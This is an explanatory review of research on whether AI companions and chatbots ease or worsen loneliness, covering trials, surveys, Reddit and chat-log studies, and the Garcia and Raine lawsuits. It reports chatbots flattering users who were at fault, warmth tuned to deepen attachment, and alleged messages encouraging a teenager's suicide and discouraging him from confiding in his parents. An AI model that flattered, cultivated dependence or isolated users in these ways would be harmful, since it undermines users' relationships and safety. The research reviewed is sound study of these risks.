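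That remark would worry Bloom, who values the pushback that friends give. These studies could not test his concern because they measured how people felt during a week at most. Something can relieve loneliness for an evening, as a drink can, without helping in the long run. To learn whether chatbots help lonely people, researchers need to know how those people feel on an ordinary day after weeks of use, and how they would have felt if they had done something else.

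Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia ran such a test with 296 students in their first semester, a time when many have left old friends and not yet made new ones. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, describes how they randomly assigned each student to one of three daily tasks for two weeks:

- texting another first-year student, whom the researchers had picked at random
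- texting "Sam", a chatbot with instructions to act as a friendly and supportive peer
- writing a one-sentence diary entry.

Students completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the study and again on day 15. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student and about 2% among those who texted Sam. It also fell by about 2% in the diary group, so texting the chatbot seems to have reduced loneliness no more than writing a single sentence.

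When the researchers analysed the messages, they found that the chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students were also in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the diary. But the better moods after each chat did not lead to less loneliness.

Li thinks the chatbot failed because students had no chance to give anything back. They expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards a human partner, which fits Turkle's complaint that a chatbot never needs anyone to listen to it. A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become an actual friend, who can invite you to a party. A third of the students paired with another student exchanged contact details at the end. This would also explain why De Freitas found chatbots as good as people while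 Li did not, because a stranger can't become a friend in De Freitas's 15 minutes but may do so in Li's two weeks.

The human pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, an advantage that students texting Sam didn't have. More importantly, the researchers supplied the human partners. A lonely student can open ChatGPT late at night but can't immediately find a friendly stranger who has promised to reply every day. The trial gives universities a good reason to pair up new students, but much less reason to take a chatbot away from a student who hasn't been paired with anyone, since those who texted Sam ended up no lonelier than the diary writers. Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, so the result may not apply to severely lonely people.

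### Attachment without much benefit

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that people can enjoy a chatbot less over time and still grow more attached to it. The researchers recruited a representative sample of 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

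Kirk and colleagues controlled how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the researchers trained another list, called a steering vector, that made the model warmer when they added it and colder when they subtracted it. They produced five versions, ranging from a formal, distant one to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about itself. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier conversations.

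At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the month, people with the warmer versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and at the end of the month they were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their social health, a combined score for loneliness and social connection, was no different (0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.10), and neither was their emotional health.

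This interval is narrow enough to make it unlikely that a warm chatbot does much more damage to people's social lives over four weeks than a cold one. But we can't tell from it whether both do damage, for the same reason that we couldn't from Fang's trial. Kirk and colleagues did run a second trial, in which 1,506 people had only one conversation and then answered questions a month later, but they didn't assign people to the two trials at random.

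They also looked for signs of dependence in individuals. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if those people also had personal rather than political conversations.

"Wanting" here meant sadness at the end of conversations, so the 23% figure does not mean that 23% of users became addicted. The average rise in sadness came mostly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot. People are often a little sad when something pleasant ends, even if they had begun to tire of it. None of this shows that users neglected friends or work. The trial does show that a company can make a chatbot harder to part with by adjusting its personality, without making its users any better off.

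A moderately warm chatbot produced the strongest attachment, while the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues compared their versions with 100 commercial and open models and found that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment. Developers could reach that level unintentionally, because they train models on people's reactions to short conversations, where warmth is most appealing.

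### Flattery and the willingness to repair a quarrel

To test the argument that AI companions make people less human, researchers have to measure people's social capacities, not just their loneliness and attachment. People can be good or bad at friendship whether they are lonely or contented. Researchers have come closest to measuring these capacities in experiments on sycophantic, or flattering, chatbots.

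Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common such flattery is. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the 11 models they tested responded that the poster was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

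They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read a chatbot's response, which either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the second, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a flattering or an unflattering chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

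People who got flattery were 28% less willing to repair the imagined conflict and 10% less willing to repair the real one. These percentages compare average ratings on a seven-point scale, and do not mean that 28% or 10% fewer people would apologise. In the second experiment, the difference was about half a point. Those who got flattery were also more convinced that they had been right, with average ratings 62% higher for the imagined conflict and 25% higher for the real one. The figures for the real conflict are more useful, because people know more about their own quarrels than about an invented one and have more reason to care how they end.

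The experiments measured what people said, straight after one conversation, that they intended to do, so they don't show that chatbots are destroying people's ability to make up after a fight. Someone who believes she was right has less reason to apologise, but she may still know how to. She might also change her mind the next morning if her husband is still upset.

The comparison group is also a problem. The unflattering chatbot in the first experiment told people they were wrong, so some of the gap may exist because it made people more willing to apologise, rather than because the flattering one made them less willing. The experiment had no group that talked to a friend, or to nobody. Friends often take our side too, sometimes with less justification than a chatbot. Without those comparisons, we can't tell whether flattering chatbots make people worse at repairing quarrels than they would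 otherwise be.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tried to isolate the effect of flattery by comparing a flattering chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or become worse at taking that person's perspective. The two teams measured different things, so this doesn't contradict Cheng's result, but it suggests flattery may affect people's view of others less than Cheng's experiments seem to imply.

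The main trial by Ibrahim and colleagues lasted three weeks and randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, often about a doubtful decision such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than those with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.20). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people (*d* = −0.03).

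An additional analysis suggests why satisfaction fell. Participants who used the neutral chatbot rated other people 0.56 points higher than the chatbot at understanding them. With the flattering chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this smaller gap was statistically linked to the drop in satisfaction. Friends may have looked worse beside a chatbot that understood everything immediately, even though they had not become less understanding.

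The change in satisfaction supports the worry about expectations better than the worry about skills. It was also an exploratory result, so it deserves less confidence than the main outcomes the researchers had named. Two of those, intellectual humility and feeling understood by other people, did not differ significantly between the flattering and neutral groups. The researchers chose topics where flattery was likely to do harm, so flattery's effect in everyday use may be smaller.

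In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single flattering conversation did change what people expected of friends and family. They thought it would take more effort to make a close friend, partner or relative understand their problem (*d* = 0.18), and they felt less need to discuss it further (*d* = 0.26). The second result fits Bloom's argument that relief removes the motive to seek people out. But people in the three-week trial did not spend less time with others, which suggests that the effect did not carry over into behaviour.

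Users are unlikely to protect themselves by choosing a more critical chatbot. People may want honest advice in general but still prefer to be told that a particular argument wasn't their fault. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% preferred the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. Participants in both of Cheng's experiments also rated the flattering answers as higher in quality.

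### Minutes, weeks and years

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things over different periods. De Freitas asked people how lonely they felt around the time of a conversation, and a kind conversation makes most people feel better. Li and Kirk also found that mood improved around each conversation, but loneliness had not fallen after two or four weeks. In Kirk's trial, the mood boost from the warmer chatbots shrank as the sessions went on.

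The results depend as much on what the chatbot is compared with as on how long the study lasts. A chatbot did about as well as a diary in Li's trial, worse than ordinary life in Fréget's, and as well as another person in De Freitas's short sessions. Fréget's result suggests that adding a daily personal conversation with an AI leaves people slightly worse off, on average, after a month. Zhao's result suggests that ordinary use of assistants is slightly harmful in the same way.

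These averages mostly describe people who were not desperately lonely. The trials recruited students, ChatGPT users and broad samples of the public, so they provide little evidence about Bloom's eighty-year-old with dementia or a man too anxious to leave his flat. Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattery did not affect people with weaker social networks more strongly than others, but they used a survey panel, which is unlikely to include many people with no social network at all.

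The lack of evidence on children is even more serious, because the fear that people will never acquire social skills is mainly about them. AI Frontiers notes that the MIT and OpenAI trial excluded everyone under 18, and the other trials that lasted more than a few days also studied adults or university students. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead simulated children, teenagers and young adults talking to six models for 30 days. It found that short tests made the models look safer than they were, especially with simulated adolescents. This is a good reason to test products for longer, but a simulation can't show how companions affect real teenagers' friendships.

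None of these trials ran long enough to test whether people permanently lose a social capacity. The longest assigned use lasted about four weeks, and Zhao's follow-up came only two weeks after participants could use AI again. If patience fades as slowly as a foreign language does, four weeks would be too short to detect the loss. The trials also relied almost entirely on self-reports. A better test would have couples discuss a real disagreement in front of observers who didn't know which of them used a chatbot, then repeat the discussion a year or two later, after a period without chatbots.

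Such a trial would be hard to run because few people would let a researcher decide whether they could use AI for two years, and those who agreed would probably be unusual. Researchers studying longer periods have mostly had to observe what people choose to do. For example, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*

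## Evidence from long-term studies and records of use

Observational studies also provide the only estimates of how many people use AI companions, and the estimates depend heavily on how they define use. For Elon University's 2026 survey, *The Rise of AI Companions*, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 American adults who use the internet. The researchers classed 27% of such adults as AI companion users and questioned 1,000 of these users at length.

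Elon University's announcement, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, describes this 27% as having "significant emotional or social interactions" with language models. That is more than the survey measured. The survey counted anyone who had used a chatbot even once in the past six months for any of seven purposes, the most common of which was entertainment.

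| Purpose in the past six months | Share of companion users | Share of all adult internet users (27% of the previous column) |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 66% | 18% |
| Advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% |
| Discussing feelings | 32% | 9% |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 8% |
| Company when lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Role-playing situations they might face | 17% | 5% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

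So about 5% of adult internet users had recently turned to a chatbot because of loneliness. That is far below 27%, but it still amounts to more than ten million people in the United States.

The wording of a question also changes how many people seem to have befriended a chatbot. Asked directly, 31% of the companion users said they considered their AI a friend. But the full tables of *The Rise of AI Companions* show that when people chose between three descriptions, 17% picked "somewhat like a friend or confidante" and 45% picked "just a tool". Most of them were using general assistants, since 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI.

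Companies give larger numbers. AI Frontiers reports that Microsoft's XiaoIce has chatted with over 660 million users since 2014 and that Snapchat's My AI has over 150 million. A total like XiaoIce's includes people who tried it once and never returned, so it is a poor measure of how many people depend on the chatbot.

The conversations collected for Zhao's deactivation trial showed that companionship is also a small share of general chatbot use. OpenAI can look for emotional use directly by running automated classifiers over its users' conversations, as Phang, Lampe and colleagues did in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. In October 2025 the company estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and that the same share had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had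 roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so each share was about 1.2 million people.

Small errors could change these estimates a lot because the signs are so rare. If a classifier wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, two-thirds of that 0.15% would be mistakes. It could also miss people who never put their attachment into words. Because the figures cover a single week, the number of people who show such signs at some point in a year is probably higher.

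### What users think has happened to them

Most Americans who have used a chatbot don't think it has changed their sense of social connection. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't change their sense of social connection* (2026) reports a survey of 504 adults, of whom 47% saw no change, 16% said it had got worse and 10% said it had got better. Another 26% had never used a chatbot.

Among the companion users Elon surveyed, 59% would rather talk to friends and family than to AI, while 11% preferred AI. Only 6% said their chatbot sometimes discouraged them from talking to other people, behaviour that Knox and colleagues feared would make users lose their friends.

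People can't easily answer these questions, though. To know whether ChatGPT has made her lonelier, a user would have to know how lonely she would be if she had never used it. The psychologist Valeria Pfeifer analysed audio recordings of over 2,000 people from 22 studies and found that the number of words people spoke per day fell by about 338 each year between 2005 and 2019. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* puts the total loss at 28%. Someone who only compared people's social lives before and after they started using AI might therefore blame chatbots for a decline that began before chatbots became popular.

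### Whether isolation or chatbot use comes first

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn tried to establish whether social chatbot use came before loneliness or after it. They surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months, asking how often people had used chatbots socially in the past four months, for example for regular conversation or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 26% to 30% of participants in each survey had used chatbots in these ways.

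Suppose a woman feels isolated in January, and by May she uses chatbots more than expected from her January use. The extra use can't have caused the earlier isolation. If many people follow this pattern, isolation predicts later chatbot use. Researchers can also test whether people who use chatbots more in May feel more isolated in September than expected from their May answers.

Folk and Dunn found both that people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. These results are consistent with loneliness and chatbot use increasing each other, a cycle that Knox and colleagues left out of their graph.

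The order of events still doesn't prove cause, because an earlier change may have caused both. If the woman's depression began to worsen in the spring, she might start talking to ChatGPT at night and only months later stop answering her friends' messages. Her chatbot use would then predict her isolation without contributing to it. Folk and Dunn asked about events such as breakups, relocations and new babies so they could adjust for them, but they couldn't adjust for changes they didn't measure. Each survey also asked about a whole four-month period, so they couldn't tell what came first within it.

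When the researchers used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but increased use no longer predicted a fall in connection. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that she would expect this, because a person's general sense of being connected is more stable than a feeling of isolation.

She may be right, but the broader measure matters more for the claim that chatbots damage relationships, because someone who had lost friends to a chatbot ought to score lower on it. The isolation measure was a single question, and answers to single questions tend to vary with mood. So the study gives some reason to think that chatbot use makes people feel more alone, but no evidence that it leaves them with weaker ties after a year, though a year may be too short for that effect to appear.

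Many participants also dropped out, and of the 2,149 people who answered at least one survey, 979 answered all four. The results would overstate loneliness if people whose social lives improved became too busy to reply, and understate it if the most isolated people stopped responding. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

### Replika users' posts before and after

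Questionnaires depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Aalto University in Finland, used Reddit posts instead, because people had written them for their own reasons long before any researcher took an interest.

The researchers searched 47,923 posts from Reddit's main Replika forum and identified 3,451 people who wrote things like "my Replika". They dated the start of each relationship from the person's first post or comment in a Replika forum, and collected everything the person had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after that date. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* puts the number of users analysed at nearly 2,000, perhaps because some had no suitable match.

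The researchers compared them with three other groups:

- 13,383 people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini
- 13,016 people who posted about the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant
- 10,055 people who posted in forums about films or cute animals and had not posted about AI assistants. Since these people had no starting date, the researchers assigned them artificial ones with the same spread as the Replika users' dates.

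The first two groups help separate the effect of using a companion from the effect of being someone who likes new technology. In each comparison, the researchers used propensity score matching, in which they estimated from people's earlier behaviour how likely each person was to become a Replika user, then compared people with similar chances. They matched people on how often they posted, the words they used and how much distress they already expressed.

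They then calculated a difference in differences. Suppose the share of posts expressing loneliness rose from 4% to 7% among Replika users and from 4% to 5% among their matches. The estimated effect would be 2 percentage points, because the matched group's 1-point rise indicates how much of the users' 3-point rise would have happened anyway.

After the starting date, Replika users wrote more about other people and expressed more grief than the comparison groups. Their posts also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Yuan and colleagues treat the grief partly as a benefit, since being able to express a loss may be a sign of coping with it.

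The comparison is weakest at the starting date, because matching can make two people alike in the year before but can't make the same thing happen to both of them that week. A man may download Replika because his wife has just died, and he would have written about grief and loneliness for months with or without a chatbot. The researchers picked the starting date for his match, who posts about films, and probably nothing terrible happened to him that day. The rise in grief makes this explanation quite plausible, since it is hard to see why a chatbot would cause grief in someone who hadn't lost anything.

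The measurements have problems too. People may have used Replika for months before first posting in a Replika forum, so the "before" year may include some of that use. Joining a companion forum could also change people's language even if their mood stayed the same, because they start writing about their feelings in a place where everyone does so.

The software that labelled posts was right about 90% of the time in tests, but when it looks for something rare, most of the posts it flags can be wrong. If 10 posts in 1,000 expressed suicidal thoughts, software with that accuracy would correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag 99. Such errors largely cancel out in a before-and-after comparison if they are equally common in both periods, but they may not be if people have begun to write more about their relationships.

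The team also interviewed 18 American users of companion apps, chosen from 573 people who responded to notices in online communities. Interviewees described getting reassurance, being able to say anything, and practising for conversations with people. Some also described relying on the chatbot too much and withdrawing from others. Yuan and colleagues interpret these accounts using a model of human relationships in which people meet, become closer and bond, and suggest that the risks change as the attachment deepens.

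Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, gives a bleaker interpretation in Aalto University's summary. She thinks companions quietly make human relationships seem more demanding, and that "over time, people stop reaching out." Ibrahim's experiments with flattering chatbots also changed what people expected of friends, but not how much time they spent with other people, and Reddit posts can't show whether someone contacted a friend. The interviews make her account believable for some users but can't show how common this withdrawal is, particularly because only active users were eligible, which excluded anyone who had tried a companion and gone back to their friends.

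### What Character.AI users reported and what they typed

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, some of whom also donated their chat histories. An early version, which had the same title as Elon's survey, found that far more users describe a chatbot as a friend or partner than name companionship as their main purpose.

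Heavier users reported slightly higher well-being overall. But at any given level of use, people who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than those who used them for other things (β = −0.48, 95% interval −0.70 to −0.25). This difference was about as large as the gap between single people and everyone else in the same analysis (−0.47). The companionship gap was wider among people who used chatbots more intensively and among those more willing to tell them personal things.

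Zhang and colleagues' measure of intensity needs careful interpretation because it combines time spent with how proud people are to say they use chatbots and how sorry they would be to lose them. A happy enthusiast and an unhappy person who talks to a character for three hours a night could get similar scores, which may be why overall intensity is associated with higher well-being.

People answered the questionnaire only once, so it can't show whether low well-being came before or after chatbot use. For the same reason, it can't support the statement in Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* that isolated users "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots". The well-being score also included questions about loneliness, social support and belonging. If loneliness leads people to seek company from a chatbot, they will score lower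 almost by definition, even if the chatbot does them no harm.

The donated chats are more informative about what people do with companions. The supplement to the Nature Human Behaviour version of *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* lists 237 donors, although Stanford's summary lists 244. The donors supplied 4,664 conversations containing 464,687 messages, or roughly 100 per conversation. Language models sorted the conversations by theme, and a conversation could have several. Emotional and social support appeared in 80.3% of them, romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0%, and dark or risky role-play in 30.7%.

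Character.AI is a place for make-believe, so this doesn't necessarily mean that four in five conversations involve someone in need of comfort. One of the supplement's examples of emotional support is a user who wants help to overcome timidity, "carry on their legacy" and play a part "in an ongoing conflict", which sounds much more like a character in a fantasy story than a lonely person. The researchers found that human readers could usually tell the themes apart, but that check didn't test whether the troubles were the user's own.

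Some users described long-term problems rooted in childhood trauma. One recalled that foster parents had called them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". Of the conversations in which people disclosed the most, 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts.

However, donors tended to have lower well-being than other users, to be single and to be more willing to disclose personal things, so their chats probably contain more distress than average. The supplement's text describes donors as heavier users of Character.AI, but in its regression, each one-point rise in intensity of use was associated with about 43% lower odds of donating (coefficient −0.57).

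To correct for who donated, the researchers used a Heckman selection model, which estimated how likely people were to donate from their age, gender, relationship status and how long they had used the service, and adjusted the results accordingly. The correction is probably incomplete because it left out well-being, disclosure and intensity, all of which predicted donation.

Selective donation can't explain the main result, though, because the gap in well-being also appeared in the survey of all 1,131 people. Zhang and colleagues also measured companionship from the chats instead of relying on what people said about their habits. A larger share of companionship conversations in someone's history still went with lower well-being (β = −0.27).

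### Lonely people choosing chatbots

The most serious rival explanation for all these findings is that unhappy people seek out AI companions, and it is clearly part of the truth. Folk and Dunn found that isolation predicted later use on both their measures. In Zhang's survey, people with smaller social networks were somewhat more likely to name companionship as their main purpose. In Elon's survey, 29% of the least sociable companion users had turned to AI when lonely, compared with 15% of the most sociable.

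*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed the most popular posts in a Reddit community of more than 27,000 people with AI partners, and found that these relationships often grew unintentionally out of practical use. An accidental beginning doesn't remove the problem, since somebody who starts by asking for help with a spreadsheet may still drift into talking about her marriage because she has nobody else to tell. Members commonly reported feeling less lonely, but people whose AI relationships had made them miserable would have less reason to post there.

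The experiments found small effects, which gives a rough idea of how much of the association comes from who chooses to use chatbots for companionship. The gap in well-being between Zhang's companionship users and other users was several times larger than the drop in loneliness in Zhao's deactivation trial. This comparison is loose because the two studies measured different things in different people. Still, it suggests that most of the gap probably existed before people started using the chatbot, unless harm builds up over months in a way that short trials miss.

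Fréget's trial found that a month of daily personal conversations with AI made people slightly lonelier, and Folk and Dunn's survey found something similar over four-month intervals. Neither result is strong enough to settle the question alone, but the trial avoids the survey's problem of unmeasured causes, and the survey follows habits that people chose for themselves. Together, they suggest that using AI for companionship more likely than not makes the average adult user feel somewhat lonelier, though the evidence that it damages their relationships is weaker.

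### Whether companions harm isolated people most

Zhang, Zhang and Liu argued in September 2026 that AI companions help people who are well connected and harm people who are isolated. For example, a woman with close friends might rehearse a difficult apology with a chatbot before making it to one of them, while a man with no friends might just keep talking to the chatbot. If this argument is right, companions would widen the gap between people who have company and people who don't.

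Some evidence suggests that AI can help people with their relationships. In an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn, described by the Association for Psychological Science, people thought of a tough conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with AI were more likely to have it than those who used AI for something irrelevant. This is one of the few results in which a chatbot seems to have helped people use a social skill, and the people it helped already had somebody to talk to.

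To find out whether companions harm isolated people more than others, researchers need to test for an interaction by checking whether the gap in well-being between companionship users and other users is wider among people with few friends. Showing that isolated people use companions more isn't enough, because each hour of use might harm them no more than it harms others, or might even benefit them.

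Zhang and colleagues at Stanford ran this test, and the result doesn't support the argument. The gap was not significantly wider among people with small networks (β = 0.07, p = 0.51), and the data were about six and a half times more probable under a model with no interaction. But only about 133 people named companionship as their main use, and the 95% interval runs from −0.14 to 0.28, so a fairly large difference remains possible. When the researchers counted everyone who described their chatbot in terms of companionship, which was half the sample, the estimate was almost zero (0.01, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.15).

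They did find an interaction between network size and overall intensity of use (β = −0.11), which they interpret as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefits of having friends. It also means that heavy use was most strongly associated with higher well-being among people who had few friends. The published coefficients imply an association of about 0.36 for people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average and 0.14 for those whose networks were one standard deviation larger. If anything, this is the opposite of the pattern in Zhang, Zhang and Liu. Stanford University's summary nevertheless links intense use among people with small networks to poor well-being. Those people did report lower well-being, but so did people with small networks who used chatbots less.

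One longer study of very lonely people is also encouraging. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, describes Chinese college students with severe loneliness who talked to Replika and were less lonely after one, three and five months. Students may have better prospects than most isolated people because they live among others their own age, and a fall in loneliness doesn't necessarily mean they made friends. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that companions generally harm isolated people.

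Zhang, Zhang and Liu could still be right about people these studies rarely reach, such as someone who hasn't left home in months and would never sign up for a survey panel. Dunn says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people, and she calls the question urgent. She advises treating chatbots like potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else. Studies of one or two thousand people are also far too small to provide much evidence about the rarest and worst outcomes, in which a user dies after months of talking to a chatbot.

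## Deaths, lawsuits and AI agent incidents

Most public information about these deaths comes from lawsuits in which families blame a chatbot company. If a boy's chat logs contain messages encouraging him to die, a chatbot can produce such messages, whatever the average user's experience. The logs may also show how a chatbot contributed to the harm, such as by discouraging someone from confiding in his mother, and researchers can then look for the same behavior in other conversations. But a single case can't show how often this happens, and it can rarely show what would have happened without the chatbot.

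AI companions have tens of millions of users, so some users will die by suicide for unrelated reasons. Among 50 million users, a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, close to the worldwide rate, would mean about 5,000 suicides a year even if companions had no effect, and more if companions attract people who are already in distress. If companions raised the risk by a tenth, another 500 users would die each year, but nobody could identify them by checking who had used a chatbot. A user's death is therefore weak evidence against a chatbot, and the chatbot's earlier messages to that user are much better evidence.

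### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother's lawsuit over son's suicide* (2026), her central allegation was that he killed himself shortly after a chatbot imitating Daenerys Targaryen, a character from *Game of Thrones*, encouraged him to. Fortune (2026) describes his conversations with the chatbot as sexualised. Garcia also sued Google and Character.AI's two founders, and her claims included negligence, wrongful death and product liability.

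The companies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit. The judge was not persuaded, and in May 2025 she let most of the claims go ahead, a decision covered in *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025). Tech Justice Law Project, a group that sues AI companies, says the ruling established that Character.AI's language model is a product and that its output is not protected speech.

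The judge ruled that Garcia could try to prove her case, but did not decide whether a chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a case this early, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and asks whether the law would then give her a remedy.

No court is likely to decide that now, because the defendants agreed to settle on 7 January 2026. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that they also settled four similar cases. The companies did not disclose the terms, and Fortune found no admission of liability in the court filings. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, the court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave both sides 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for a good reason.

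A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and would make a dead boy's messages public. So the settlement is weak evidence about what caused his death. It also means experts for the two sides will not debate the complete chat logs in public, and that debate would have been more useful to researchers than the outcome.

They would have argued partly about when Sewell's troubles began. JURIST writes that he had been struggling with his mental health. If this started before he used the app, he might have been in danger without it, although a chatbot could still have made things worse. The case against the chatbot would be stronger if his troubles began after months of intimate conversation with an invented character.

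### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, who used ChatGPT rather than a companion app, died in April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matt and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from their lawyers at Tech Justice Law Project, alleges that ChatGPT validated and encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him act on them. The Raines also believe that ChatGPT dissuaded him from telling them what he was thinking, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Raine v. OpenAI*.

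This last allegation matters most to the argument about relationships. Giving a boy dangerous information is a safety failure that could also happen with a search engine, but persuading him to keep a secret from his parents comes between him and the people most likely to help. If the logs support the Raines' allegation, the case is an extreme example of displacement, and it involved a general assistant rather than a companion app.

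The Raines also claim that OpenAI had technology for blocking users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They are comparing ChatGPT with a safer version of itself, which is one of the two comparisons Knox and colleagues use to define harm. The Raines could be right about this even if ChatGPT does most teenagers no harm.

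OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. In a court filing quoted by Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company argued that, to the extent anything can be called a cause, the harm came at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services. The list is not an admission, since companies often improve a product after an accident.

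"Unforeseeable" is the weakest word in OpenAI's answer. Six months after Adam died, the company estimated that over a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. That doesn't prove what OpenAI knew when he died, but it would be hard to call such conversations unforeseeable today.

The chat logs can show what ChatGPT wrote, but its effect on the boy is harder to establish because nobody can observe what he would have done without it. A jury would have to infer that effect from the order of events, what else was happening in his life, and whether he seemed to change his mind after particular replies.

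### What a trial could decide

The Raines' case has not gone to trial. The Superior Court of California (2026) joined it with other ChatGPT cases despite their opposition, and paused all of them until a trial judge was assigned. The order was issued in February 2026 and involved twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By July, lawyers were telling the judge that the total could soon double from about two dozen to 50 or more, Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Swift expects the litigation may last years. On 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

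Much of the argument so far is about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a family has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was defective because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. As *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains, courts have usually treated software as a service, to which strict liability doesn't apply, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT is a service. The Florida court treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product (*The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, National Law Review, 2026), but a California court doesn't have to follow that ruling.

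The families could therefore lose part of their case for a reason unrelated to what ChatGPT did to their children. They could also win without proving that ChatGPT was the main cause. Jurors in a civil case only have to find the family's account more likely than not, and under California law a defect generally has to be a substantial factor in the harm, even if other causes contributed. A verdict for the Raines would be good evidence about Adam's case but little evidence about other teenagers who use ChatGPT.

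### What the other plaintiffs complain of

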